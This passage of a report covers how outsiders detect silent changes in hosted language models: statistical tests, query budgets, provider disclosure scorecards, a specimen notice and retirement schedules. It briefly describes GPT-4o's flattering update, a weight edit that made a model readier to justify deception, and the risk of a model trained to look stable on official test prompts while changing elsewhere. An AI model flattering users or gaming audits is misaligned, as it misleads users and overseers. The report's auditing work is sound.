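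In a trial, the researchers queried 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight changes, counting only those that lasted at least four days. One matched the public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, which had redirected requests for an older Mistral model to an entirely different one. That match is better evidence than the earlier study had for any of its 37 alarms. Because of the four-day rule, this version of the test confirms a change several days after users start to receive it.

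#### Current models

Most of the evidence that these methods work comes from small open models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, to find a way to catch resellers that secretly substitute a cheaper model. Its auditor asks five simple questions, such as a request to pick one item from a list, 50 times each. It then compares the pattern of choices with 5,000 answers collected beforehand from the genuine model. For the four models examined most closely, the auditor was right more than 99.5% of the time. But swapping one model for another is a large change, and a routine update might barely alter the pattern.

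| Method | What the tester needs | Detection | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text answers from both versions | 77.4% median power against compression and watermarks | 5% in simulations, 1% in the audit | Under $1 per audit, or $146 a year if hourly |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | AUC 0.915 | Depends on the threshold; unknown in the field | $0.14 a year, hourly |
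| Near-ties | Text answers, with earlier ones stored | AUC 0.9 | Depends on the threshold; one of eight field alarms confirmed | $2.20 a year, hourly |
| Simple choices | Text answers, with 5,000 earlier ones stored | Over 99.5% correct verdicts for four models | Set at 5% | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit |

The yearly costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. At these prices, a university department or a consumer group could watch every major model.

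A fault that affects few requests can still go undetected. Anthropic's routing error initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, so a tester sending 250 independent queries would have encountered it about twice on average.

### Changed or worse

Sensitive detection methods also flag harmless changes. In Miao and colleagues' experiments, small changes to the settings or the system prompt were often flagged even though the model was the same. Log-probability tracking can't distinguish new server hardware from a retrained model. Gao and colleagues found that their distance measure explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on coding problems. When GPT-4's accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 86.6% to 82.4% in 2023, 12.2% of its answers had changed, so the June version had corrected some old mistakes while making new ones.

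To show that a model has become worse, a tester has to define "worse" and measure it. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test for this. The old and new versions answer the same prompts, and an automatic scorer rates every answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. The test works like a series of bets that the two sets of scores differ. The tester starts with a stake of 1. For each batch of prompts, a small neural network trained on the earlier batches sets the bet, and the stake grows if the scores differ in the way the network predicted. The tester declares a change when the stake reaches 20.

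If the two versions behave identically, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever turning 1 into 20 is at most 5%. If they differ enough for the stake to grow by half with each batch, the stake passes 20 after eight batches. The tester can look at the result after every batch and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which is particularly useful when a notice period is running out. With an ordinary test, repeated looks increase the risk of a false alarm. The tester can also set a tolerance, which reduces the winnings from each bet so that trivial differences don't add up to an alarm.

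Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training and made ten altered versions of each. Their test, set to tolerate no change, detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time with up to 2,000 prompts. It needed only hundreds of prompts to detect larger changes, and its false alarm rate stayed below 5%. However, the test doesn't explain a shift, and Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that auditors also need to know how the update caused it to be able to fix it.

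### How many queries a harmful change requires

A tester who wants to compare how often two versions do something harmful can calculate the number of queries in advance. The standard formula is

n per version = (z for significance + z for power)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ is the old rate and p₂ the new one. The z values come from the normal distribution and express how sure the tester wants to be. For a two-sided false-alarm rate of 5%, z is 1.96, and for an 80% chance of detecting a real change it is 0.84. The square of their sum is about 7.85. If a harmful behaviour rises from 1% of answers to 2%, the tester needs

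7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300 queries per version.

| Change in the rate | Queries per version, one behaviour | Queries per version, 200 behaviours at once |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 75% (the clinic's emergencies) | 97 | 250 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 6,000 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 | 61,000 |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 235,000 | 608,000 |

The hypothetical clinic's 120 past emergencies are therefore just enough to detect the fall from 90% to 75%. The clinic may need fewer, because it gives both versions the same cases and can compare their answers case by case.

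Detecting that a rate has doubled takes about ten times as many queries when the rate is ten times lower. Small drops in a common behaviour also take many queries to detect. Anthropic's instruction to Claude Code to write less caused a 3% drop in one set of evaluations. If that meant the share of tasks completed fell from 80% to 77%, a tester would have needed about 2,900 coding tasks per version to detect it, and each task can take minutes.

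The last column is for a tester who doesn't know which behaviour to worry about and so checks 200 of them. At a 5% false-alarm rate for each, about ten would appear to have changed even if none had. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by 200, which raises the z needed for significance from 1.96 to 3.66. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% then takes 6,000 queries instead of 2,300, a modest increase for checking 200 times as many behaviours. But this assumes that the same answers can be used to check all 200 behaviours. If each behaviour needs its own prompts, the total is 1.2 million queries per version.

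A test may miss very rare behaviours entirely. If a model does something once in 10,000 answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* queries is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, so a tester needs about 7,000 queries for an even chance and 30,000 for a 95% chance. Even so, if each of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT every week in spring 2025 had asked one question a week, about 50,000 of them would have encountered such a behaviour each week.

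Testers need fewer queries if they choose prompts likely to bring out the behaviour. Suppose GPT-4o had praised an eating disorder in 10% of conversations designed to elicit praise, and the April 2025 update had raised this to 60%. About a dozen conversations with each version would have been enough to detect the change. The result would be a good reason to delay a launch, though it wouldn't show how often ordinary users get such answers.

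Grading errors can greatly increase the number of queries a tester needs. Suppose an automatic grader catches every harmful answer but also wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If the rate of harmful answers rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, the rate of flagged answers rises from about 1.1% to 1.2%, and the tester needs about 182,000 queries per version instead of 23,500 to detect the change. If a person reviewed every flagged answer, 23,500 queries per version would be enough. That would mean reviewing about 540 answers across both versions, which would take 27 hours at three minutes each.

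### Side effects that nobody thought to measure

All of these calculations assume that the tester has a list of behaviours to test for. A list like the one OpenAI used for its launch tests in April 2025 would have missed sycophancy. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method that doesn't need a list.

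The method starts by sorting a large collection of prompts into groups on related subjects and giving them to both versions. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from each group and writes a hypothesis about how the versions differ. A second language model receives the hypothesis and fresh answers and, without being told which version wrote them, scores how well each answer fits one version or the other. The hypothesis is kept if the scores separate the versions better than chance. A statistical correction is meant to limit false findings to 5% of the hypotheses kept. This is less strict than dividing the 5% by the number of tests, so the method is more likely to detect real changes.

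The researchers first gave a model hidden instructions to adopt one of 36 personas, such as a particular attitude or interest. The method identified the persona in every run, even from prompts on other subjects. They then applied it to three real interventions:

- Engineers had trained a Llama model on another model's written reasoning. It stayed on the subject better, as one would expect, but it also rejected harmful requests more consistently.
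- The researchers changed ten facts in a Llama model by editing its weights directly. The edited model often drifted into talk of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union and became more willing to justify harm or deception. A conventional test based on yes-or-no answers showed almost no change.
- Engineers had tried to make a Llama model forget Harry Potter. Its answers to prompts about personality and values hadn't measurably changed, but it left more factual statements incomplete or got them wrong.

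The second result matters most for oversight, because a notice that accurately described the edit as a correction of ten facts would have given nobody a reason to test for deception. The method is also cheap. Each hypothesis cost about $0.09 to produce and check, or about $18 for the 200 hypotheses for one intervention.

This method would probably have detected GPT-4o's flattery, but it can miss other changes. It compares typical answers, so it can miss rare failures, and it evaluates each answer separately, so it can miss changes that develop over a conversation. Its results also depend on the prompts. Pope and colleagues recommend it for audits after a change, but a tester with early access to the new version could also run it before the change reaches users.

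### From queries to days of notice

Sampling is the quick part of detecting a change. At ten queries a second, a tester can collect 2,300 answers from each version in about eight minutes and 235,000 from each in 13 hours. Even the 2.4 million queries for 200 separate behaviours take less than three days, if the provider's usage limits and terms of service allow them.

Designing the measure takes longer. Someone who wants to test for flattery has to decide where politeness ends, write prompts, try them out and check that different graders agree. This can easily take several weeks the first time. Afterwards the tester can use the same measure for every new version, so an organisation that already has its tests needs much shorter notice than one that starts designing them after the change is announced.

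Long conversations are slow to grade. If a person needs ten minutes to read each one, reading 2,300 from each of the two versions takes about 770 hours, or roughly two weeks for a team of ten. Automatic graders greatly reduce this time, but somebody has to check their results.

Some harms take time to develop. To find out whether a new version makes people more dependent or isolated, researchers might need two weeks to recruit volunteers, six weeks of ordinary use and two weeks for analysis. More computers can't shorten the six weeks. The study would take ten weeks, longer than Anthropic's 60-day minimum notice for retirements and far longer than the two weeks' warning that Google and Microsoft give of a new default.

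A tester also needs something to compare the new version with. Chen and colleagues could run their study because OpenAI kept the March version available after releasing the June one. The betting test and the search for side effects each put the same prompts to both versions. Without an overlap period, the tester must rely on stored answers from the old version. These work well for questions prepared in advance, such as near-ties or simple choices, but are little help when a user reports an alarming answer the day after the switch, because nobody can ask the old version the same question.

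Warning time and overlap therefore serve different purposes. As the clinic's case showed, a long warning is of little use to testers who can't open the new version until the switch. If a provider switches without warning but keeps the old version for 60 days, testers can compare the two properly, but the public is already using the new one. To catch a harmful change before it reaches users, testers need the overlap to begin before the switch. One or two weeks would probably be enough for an organisation that has its measures ready and trusts its automatic grading. A study of slow effects would need about ten weeks, and for most updates it will have to continue after release, with the old version still running so that people can go back to it.

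## What public changelogs reveal and what a notice should say

Outsiders who test a new version need to know exactly which versions they are comparing and what to look for. Providers could include this information in their public documents, but most publish much less about how an existing model has changed than about new models and prices.

### What nine providers disclose

To measure this, Abraham and Bucknall wrote a scorecard of 29 questions about version names, changelogs, retirement, safety tests, reproducible answers, outside monitoring and whether a company's chatbot matches its API. They applied it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The maximum score is 37 points, or 35 for the two companies without a comparable chatbot.

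One researcher did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded a source for every score. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how closely two raters would have agreed. A low score means outsiders can't find the information, though the company may still keep good records internally.

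The average score was 16.4 out of 37, or 44%. OpenAI scored highest with 23, though Cohere's 22 was a slightly higher percentage of the points available to it. Meta scored 8, but its API was partly behind a waiting list during the study, which limited what the researcher could check.

| What an outsider can find | Providers |
|---|---|
| Dates or version numbers in model names | 9 of 9 |
| A public changelog | 8 of 9 |
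| Numerical results of safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| Instructions for staying on one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Descriptions of how a version's behaviour changed | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| Changelog entries that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| A list of the snapshots that aliases point to | 2 of 9 |
| Safety tests that name the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way to confirm that the model being served is the one tested | 0 of 9 |

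The paper gives the number of providers that describe behaviour changes as four in its text but three in the score beside it. Either way, it is fewer than half.

Abraham and Bucknall also put four questions to each of seven hosting services, which run other companies' models. Six of the seven scored three out of four, but only Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it runs each model. The others could be serving a compressed copy without their customers knowing.

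### Safety tests that outsiders can't tie to a model

The last line of the table gives the study's main finding, which limits how anyone can use the safety results that most providers publish.

Suppose an auditor wants to check the results for GPT-5. OpenAI's forty-page system card gives scores by category of harm but doesn't link them to a dated snapshot. If the auditor runs similar tests and gets a worse result, the model may have changed, or OpenAI may have tested a different one. The auditor also can't look up which content rules applied to the tested version, because OpenAI's usage policies cover the whole service. None of the nine providers ties its content policy to a model version.

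Anthropic came closest to showing that the model it tested is the one customers use. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, which customers can call by a fixed name. However, some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but it doesn't describe the model people use. Customers also have to trust Anthropic that the fixed name leads to the tested snapshot.

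A firmer link is technically possible. Replicate, a hosting service, identifies each deployment by a content hash, a short code calculated from its files. Changing a single character in the files produces a different hash. Replicate keeps old versions available, so a tester can write down the hash and call the same version months later. Abraham and Bucknall take this as evidence that other companies could do the same.

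They are probably right about fixed versions, but a hash would prove less for a closed model than for an open one. OpenAI could publish a hash of its weights without revealing them, but outsiders could not recalculate it from the model's answers, so someone with server access, such as an auditor, would have to confirm that the files in use match. The hash would also have to cover the system prompt, filters and router, or the company could change any of these without changing the hash.

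### What changelogs leave out

The changelogs cover launches and prices in detail. In October 2026, OpenAI published 19 entries in its API changelog, on subjects such as new voices, caching prices and privacy paperwork. Only one recorded a new model behind an existing name. On October 7, OpenAI moved the alias chat-latest to the model then in ChatGPT. Neither that entry nor the three previous entries of this kind, from May 28 to August 6, described any difference in behaviour. OpenAI does advise developers to use other models in finished products.

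*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), an early scoring of developers' openness, awarded a point for a changelog only if it described each change clearly enough for a technical reader. OpenAI has sometimes met that standard. In February 2026 it told customers that GPT-5.2 would run about 40% faster and that the weights were unchanged, so a customer who noticed a new problem could suspect the speedup but rule out new weights. In March it fixed a small fault in how GPT-5.4 processed images and told customers that they needed to do nothing, though those who had adjusted a product to work around the fault might have needed to change it again.

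DeepSeek's *Change Log* lists each of the ten releases behind the alias deepseek-chat. Two came a week apart, on September 22 and 29, 2025. The hypothetical clinic, which needs 18 days to check a new version, would still have been testing the first when the second replaced it.

Every before-and-after score in those entries went up. The entries contain very few warnings, though one, for a sister model, was that complex tasks might use more tokens. A customer could learn from them that the model had improved at mathematics, but not whether it had become more likely to flatter or less likely to recommend a doctor.

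In April 2026, DeepSeek gave three months' notice that it would discontinue the alias deepseek-chat. By then it had introduced a more specific name, deepseek-v4-flash, but this became an alias too. On July 31, DeepSeek pointed the name to a retrained version of the model. On September 10, it retired V4 Flash and sent requests for deepseek-v4-flash to V4.1 Flash, which has a different architecture. Customers learned of the September change on the day it happened.

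Even an accurate list of improvements can leave out a change that matters to a particular customer. *Zeno* (2023), a study of how engineers evaluate models, describes a team whose product had to detect filler words such as "um". Google's speech-to-text service stopped transcribing them after an update, so the team switched to Amazon's. Google's engineers could reasonably have seen the cleaner transcripts as an improvement.

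### Terms that discourage outside checks

If the documents are incomplete, outsiders can test the models themselves, but the providers' terms may discourage them. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine providers as restricting benchmarking. Only Cohere's terms mention it explicitly. The other five, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, restrict the use of their services for competing products, which could plausibly cover benchmarking.

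The headline figure probably overstates the legal obstacle for university researchers, because they are not building competing products. The uncertainty still matters to anyone whose research depends on an account the company can close. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports named benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing by auditors, academics and others working on governance. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a set time.

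Outsiders also face technical obstacles. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does not return log probabilities or let developers set the temperature. This rules out log-probability tracking and the near-tie method, which needs a very low temperature. Outsiders can still compare ordinary text answers, but this costs more.

### Which changes should require disclosure

Laws and company policies often require a developer to act after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining either word. Abraham and Bucknall suggest replacing these words with three triggers, each with its own duty.

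| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores or in refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full safety evaluation and, where relevant, reconsider the model's legal status |
| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move beyond a set threshold, for example in meaning or in how often they follow a required format | Update the model's documentation |
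| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, retrieval, routing, tools, reasoning budget or tokenizer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed time |

The component trigger would have covered several of the changes that users had trouble identifying. Anthropic would have needed one entry when it lowered Claude Code's reasoning effort and another when it instructed Claude Code to write less. xAI would also have needed an entry for Grok's outdated instructions, although it would first have had to notice that its code update had introduced them.

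The system handles the GPT-4o update of April 2025 less well. OpenAI's safety tests looked good, so the capability trigger would probably not have gone off. The drift trigger probably would have, since users noticed the difference within a weekend, but it would only have required OpenAI to update its documents. Drift can be the first sign of a harm that nobody has a test for. A better rule would require someone to read a sample of the changed answers before release when drift is large.

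The triggers also set no notice period for the changes a provider must disclose, so a provider could comply by logging a new filter after switching it on. To protect users, the provider would have to measure drift before release and disclose the result while the old version was still the default.

### Averages that hide who loses

A notice also needs to describe the change in a form that people can use. *Model ChangeLists* (Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues, 2024) proposes a report that lists the kinds of input, called slices, on which a model has become better or worse.

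Their starting point is that an average can hide a lot of damage. When answers are simply right or wrong, an update fixes some and breaks others:

average change = share fixed − share broken.

An update that fixes 4% of answers and breaks none improves accuracy by four points. So does one that fixes 20% and breaks 16%, but it is far riskier for someone who depends on particular answers. The researchers therefore add a measure of inconsistency, σ, where

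σ² = (share fixed + share broken) − (share fixed − share broken)².

σ is about 0.2 for the safer update and about 0.6 for the riskier one. Google's image-labelling service improved by 0.7 points between November 2020 and February 2022, with a σ of 0.172. Those two figures imply that about 1.8% of labels went from wrong to right and about 1.1% went from right to wrong, or roughly three broken for every five fixed.

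To find the slices, software places similar images close together and groups those on which the old and new versions differ. It suggests a description for each group, such as "cats near windows and doors". A person corrects the description, then labels a small sample to check that it fits. The provider publishes the slices in a searchable list.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tried this on updates to three image-labelling services and three language models. They found 63 cases in which an update made an image service significantly worse on a slice, usually by more than five points. Google's accuracy on stop signs fell by over 60 points, and its accuracy at recognising people in black-and-white photographs fell by 17.7 points, which would matter to a newspaper searching its archive. Some of these drops may have come from renamed labels, because the researchers ignored labels they couldn't match to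 their own list. A customer whose software looked for the old label would have seen the same drop.

The evidence from language models was weaker. An update to GPT-3 raised its average score on a question-answering test, improving 21.2% of the answers and making 14% worse. But the slices were small, and the declines on subjects such as basketball were not statistically significant. The lists were also incomplete. In the image services, the slices accounted for only 5% to 17% of the inconsistency, so a customer could find nothing relevant on the list and still be affected.

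The researchers then interviewed eight people, five who produced models and three who used them, and demonstrated a list for Google's service. All five producers said they usually notified users of updates, though two said some changes went out without notice. Their notices focused on new abilities. One producer said paying customers might get more detailed figures under a confidentiality agreement. The users found the notices vague, and one was annoyed at having missed an email about an upgrade.

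Some participants thought vague notices were tolerable because serious customers test updates on their own data. A developer whose project had no test set replied that people were "probably overestimating" how good such tests were.

All eight said a list like this could persuade them to stay with an old version, but some doubted that providers would keep that version running. Seven wanted to upload their own data. The participants were reacting to a demonstration, not deciding on an actual update, and eight people are too few to show how customers would behave in a real migration.

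### A specimen notice

The following notice describes an update by Larkfield, an invented company. It includes the links between versions and tests that the scorecard showed were missing, and the losses that producers tend to leave out.

| Item | Notice of March 1, 2027 |
|---|---|
| In brief | On March 22, the name lark-3 moves to a new version. It is better at factual questions. It recognises fewer medical emergencies and often adds text around computer code. Test it first if you use it for either. |
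| Versions | Old: lark-3-2027-01-12. New: lark-3-2027-03-01. The chat app will switch between the same two snapshots on the same day. The public log contains hashes of the weights and settings. |
| Weights | Further training, with a new reward signal based on users' ratings. |
| System layer | One new sentence in the system prompt asks for shorter answers; the log has the full text. Medical filter 9 replaces filter 8. The router, tools, reasoning effort and numerical precision stay the same. |
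| Expected effects | Shorter answers and fewer factual errors. Larkfield did not expect the losses on emergencies and code. |
| Safety tests | The system card reports tests of the new snapshot with filter 9. |
| Tests not run | Conversations of more than 20 messages; languages other than English and Spanish; effects on users over several weeks. Two of nine staff testers found the new version too eager to agree. |
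| Dates | March 1: both versions open to all customers. March 22: lark-3 and the chat app switch. May 31: the old version stops. |
| How to use both | Call either snapshot by its full name. A setting keeps the old system prompt and filters. Chat users can return to the old version until May 31. |
| Problems | Write to the change desk, which replies within two working days and can postpone the switch. |

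Larkfield gave the same cases to both versions and attached the results.

| Behaviour | Cases | Old | New | Cases that improved | Cases that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends emergency care when needed | 2,000 | 90% | 86% | 70 | 150 |
| Answers factual questions correctly | 5,000 | 81% | 84% | 310 | 160 |
| Refuses harmless requests | 3,000 | 2% | 3.5% | 20 | 65 |
| Praises an obviously bad plan | 1,000 | 6% | 5% | 25 | 15 |
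| Returns code with nothing around it | 500 | 97% | 71% | 10 | 140 |

The clinic would know from the first lines that it had to test the new version. The four-point fall is within the clinic's tolerance of ten, but its cases may differ from Larkfield's. The clinic would have 21 days to do 18 days of work. The old version would run for ten weeks after the switch, long enough to study slow effects, though most of the public would by then be using the new one.

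The line about tests not run might be the most useful one for an independent researcher. It includes two employees' doubts about the model's eagerness to agree, and the line on weights gives a likely cause. OpenAI knew comparable facts about GPT-4o in April 2025 but didn't publish them. The table gives little reason for concern about flattery, but it covers only short exchanges, so a researcher would know to test long ones.

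Once Larkfield had written the cases, it could run all 11,500 on each version in about 20 minutes, so the figures would not have to delay the notice. Some details, such as exactly what a filter blocks or how much help the model gives with weapons, could be useful to attackers, so Larkfield would have to send those to external overseers in confidence.

### Gaming and notice fatigue

When crossing a threshold triggers a burdensome duty, a provider has a reason to stay just below it. It could train a model to keep its answers steady on the official prompts while its behaviour changed on other prompts. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge this and suggest changing the official prompts regularly or letting qualified outsiders test with prompts that the provider never sees. They expect either measure to reduce gaming but not end it.

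Scores on new prompts can't be compared with scores on old ones, so testers would have to run the new prompts on both versions, which requires an overlap period. Small declines can also add up without notice if the provider compares each version only with the one before. For example, if only a fall of more than five points requires notice, four updates that each lower a score by three points could take it from 90 to 78 without any. Comparing each version with the last one the provider gave notice of would require notice at the second update, when the total fall reaches six points. The component trigger is harder to game this way because it applies whatever the test scores are, though a provider could still describe a change too vaguely for the entry to be useful.

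The opposite worry is that customers will get so many notices that they stop reading them. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, argue that disclosing every update would overload people and disrupt their work. They also reject disclosing nothing, because people learn from experience when to trust a system, and that experience can mislead them after an unannounced change. Users had trouble noticing model updates in *What Lies Beneath?*, which combined an online experiment with a diary study of people identifying faces in historical photographs.

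Ferrario and Hatherley propose setting the threshold for reporting a change according to who is reading. A doctor treating an emergency has no time for technical documentation and needs to hear only of changes that affect how far to trust the model's answer. The people who maintain the hospital's software need to know much more. This works well for a medical device with a known purpose but is harder for a general model, because the provider doesn't know what its customers use it for, as one producer told Eyuboglu and colleagues.

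Abraham and Bucknall don't address notice fatigue, and their component trigger could produce a log entry for every edit to a system prompt. But providers need not email customers about every entry. Customers' software could read the log and alert them only to changes in behaviours they had chosen, or the provider could run test cases that customers had uploaded and email those whose results got worse. Only two of the nine providers publish a changelog that software can read as a feed.

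Emails about new models behind an alias would be infrequent enough to read. Even deepseek-chat would have generated only about one every two months.

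## Retirement schedules for models sold through an API

Providers seldom give advance notice of a change in a model's behaviour, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google each publish their terms for withdrawing models. The table gives OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms as of late 2026, and Microsoft's and Google's as of May 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
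| Minimum notice, standard models | 6 months | 60 days | 60 days by email, with the date public from launch | None stated |
| Minimum notice, other models | 3 months for specialised variants and image models; as little as 2 weeks for previews | 60 days for every publicly released model | 30 days for previews | None stated |
| How customers learn | Email to active users, web page, date field in the API | Email to active users of Anthropic's own API, web page | Email to owners of active deployments, service alerts, date field in the API | Dates on a web page |
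| Guaranteed life | None stated | An earliest retirement date for each model, usually a year after release | 18 months, or 12 for some other companies' models | None in general; earliest dates for some models |
| Overlap with the replacement | No separate promise | No separate promise | About 90 days on the global service, 30 on reserved regional capacity | The next stable version comes out before Google announces the date |
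| Exceptions | Safety or compliance | None stated | Security or compliance | None stated |

Azure customers can plan furthest ahead, while Google's have the weakest assurance of notice. Google's cloud terms of service include a deprecation policy with a fixed minimum period, but according to Google Cloud's *Generative AI on Vertex AI deprecations*, the policy applies only to the products it lists. One software module on that page had a year between deprecation and removal. For models sold through its separate Gemini API, Google lists only the earliest possible shutdown dates and promises "advance notice" of no particular length, according to a passage that the developer jakejohnson quoted on the forum Hacker News. On June 15, 2026, Google gave users of its Imagen 4 image generators about two months' notice, until August 17, according to Tech Dev Notes (2026), a site that reproduces Google's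 changelog.

### How Anthropic's six months became 60 days

Anthropic used to promise at least six months' notice and a "Guaranteed Available Until" date at least one year after launch, according to an older copy of its page. A footnote reduced the notice to 60 days for the Claude 1 family, because customers used it less than newer models. The copy lists a deprecation of September 4, 2024, but not the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dated October 22, so it was probably made between those dates. By late October 2025, Anthropic was promising 60 days' notice for all publicly released models.

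On June 30, 2025, Anthropic gave 189 days' notice to users of Claude Opus 3, but on August 13 it gave users of Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 70 to 77 days, depending on which of the three retirement dates on its pages is used. Anthropic therefore probably changed its policy that summer, though it may have given the shorter notice first and edited the policy page later.

Some customers chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the provider's web page still promised six months' notice, but they got less than three. The model did stay available for its guaranteed life, which ran only to June 2025. A commitment on a web page gives customers little protection if the provider can shorten it for models they already depend on.

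OpenAI has made a similar change for image models. On June 2, 2026, it gave users of three image models six months' notice. In August, its description of the class of models that get three months' notice still didn't mention image models, but by mid-November it did. On November 10, OpenAI gave 92 days' notice to users of gpt-image-2.

### Counting the days

Anthropic announced the retirement of Claude Opus 4 on April 14, 2026, and shut it down 62 days later, on June 15. OpenAI announced on April 22 that it would withdraw a December 2024 snapshot of its reasoning model o1. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reported that the shutdown took place as planned on October 23, so customers had 184 days' notice.

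| Model and host | Announced | Shutdown date | Days | Host's stated minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, Anthropic | April 14, 2026 | June 15, 2026 | 62 | 60 days |
| o1, OpenAI | April 22, 2026 | October 23, 2026 | 184 | 6 months |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots, OpenAI | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | 92 | 6 months |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic | February 19, 2026 | April 20, 2026 | 60 | 60 days |
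| Claude 3 Haiku, Amazon, most regions | March 10, 2026 | September 10, 2026 | 184 | 6 months |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Amazon, Zurich and São Paulo | October 13, 2026 | November 13, 2026 | 31 | 6 months |

Either period would be long enough for the hypothetical clinic, which needs 18 days if it can test the replacement from the start. But the clinic would have to repeat this work often. Anthropic tells users that it has historically deprecated most models around a year after release.

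The GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 notice is about half as long as OpenAI's policy requires. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), a guide for website owners, noted the shortfall and found no reason for it in OpenAI's entry. The last weeks of the notice period fall over Christmas and New Year, when many organisations have few staff available for testing. The entry lists only dated snapshots, but most website plugins use undated names such as gpt-4o-mini. Digital Matters advised owners to assume the undated names would stop working too.

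Notices can also contain mistakes. *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces the company's email of April 2026. According to a correction at the top, OpenAI is not withdrawing one of its text-embedding models after all. A user noticed that the email listed an October shutdown date for a GPT-4 preview that had already stopped working in March. One speech model temporarily disappeared from OpenAI's list, and a user who had hoped to keep it decided to change providers.

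### One model, several end dates

The host decides when a model retires, and many customers use a host other than the developer. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku on its own API on April 20, 2026, but Amazon's cloud business, AWS, kept it available on its Bedrock service until September 10 in most regions, 143 days longer. For models that launched on Bedrock before September 7, 2026, AWS promises in *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* at least 12 months of availability and six months' notice.

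Customers in other regions got less notice. AWS kept Claude 3 Haiku running in Seoul, Mumbai, Singapore, Zurich, São Paulo and central Canada after September, then announced in October that it would shut the model down there in November. Customers had between 31 and 43 days, even though AWS promises six months on the same page. Those who had followed the shutdowns elsewhere could have guessed that their region would be next, but they had no date to plan for until October.

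Microsoft can also retire a model before OpenAI does. It retired the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o on its regional Standard service on March 31, 2026, more than nine months before OpenAI's retirement date. But customers with fine-tuned copies of that snapshot can keep them on Azure until October 2027, according to the schedule Microsoft published in May 2026, while OpenAI's customers lose theirs in January 2027.

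Some hosts now use different terms for different models. AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets a notice period of either six months or 45 days for models launched since September 7, 2026, and each model's documentation lists the one that applies. GPT-6.1 Sol instead follows OpenAI's terms, including the exceptions for safety and compliance. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, emails customers only 14 days before a retirement, though it may adjust the timing to fit the schedules of developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

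A customer who uses a model through a cloud platform needs to know the platform's retirement date as well as the developer's. Anthropic emails retirement notices only to customers with active deployments on its own API, and tells cloud customers to check the dates themselves.

A later retirement date on another platform can be useful to an external overseer. A researcher who lost Claude 3 Haiku on Anthropic's API in April could have continued a comparison on Bedrock until September, but only with an account that already used the model. AWS doesn't let new customers adopt a model after announcing its retirement, and existing customers may lose access after 15 days without using it. The model's developer may also raise the price after three months. Azure closes models to new customers after a year, and Google closes them a month before retirement. Closing a model to new customers keeps new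 projects from building on something that will soon disappear, but it also shuts out researchers who become interested in the model only when they hear it is being retired. Anthropic used to close deprecated models to new customers too, but its current definition of "deprecated" doesn't mention this.

### What the schedules leave out

The schedules protect customers from losing a model without warning, but not from unexpected behavior in its replacement. OpenAI's entry for o1, for example, doesn't include whether the newer model refuses more requests, gives longer answers or makes different mistakes. OpenAI advises customers to run typical requests on both models and compare the results.

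The recommended replacement can change while customers are testing it. OpenAI announced on June 11, 2026, that it would shut down GPT-5 on December 11. In early August it recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement, but by November 18 it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. On that date, customers had 23 days left to move to the newly recommended model. They could still move to the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had not deprecated.

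The pages also make it hard to reconstruct what providers told customers at the time. Anthropic's April 2026 entry for Opus 4 now lists Claude Opus 4.8 as the replacement. The earliest retirement date for Opus 4.8 is May 28, 2027, which suggests it came out on May 28, 2026, about six weeks after the announcement. Anthropic must have updated the entry, so anyone investigating a failed migration would need an archived copy to learn which model it originally recommended.

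Customers' complaints and the providers' own documentation give an idea of what can break:

- Anthropic's models from Claude 4.7 onwards return an error if a program sets the temperature to anything but the default. A program that set it to zero for steadier answers would stop working after a move from Opus 4 to Opus 4.8. The same restriction rules out the near-tie test for outside monitoring.
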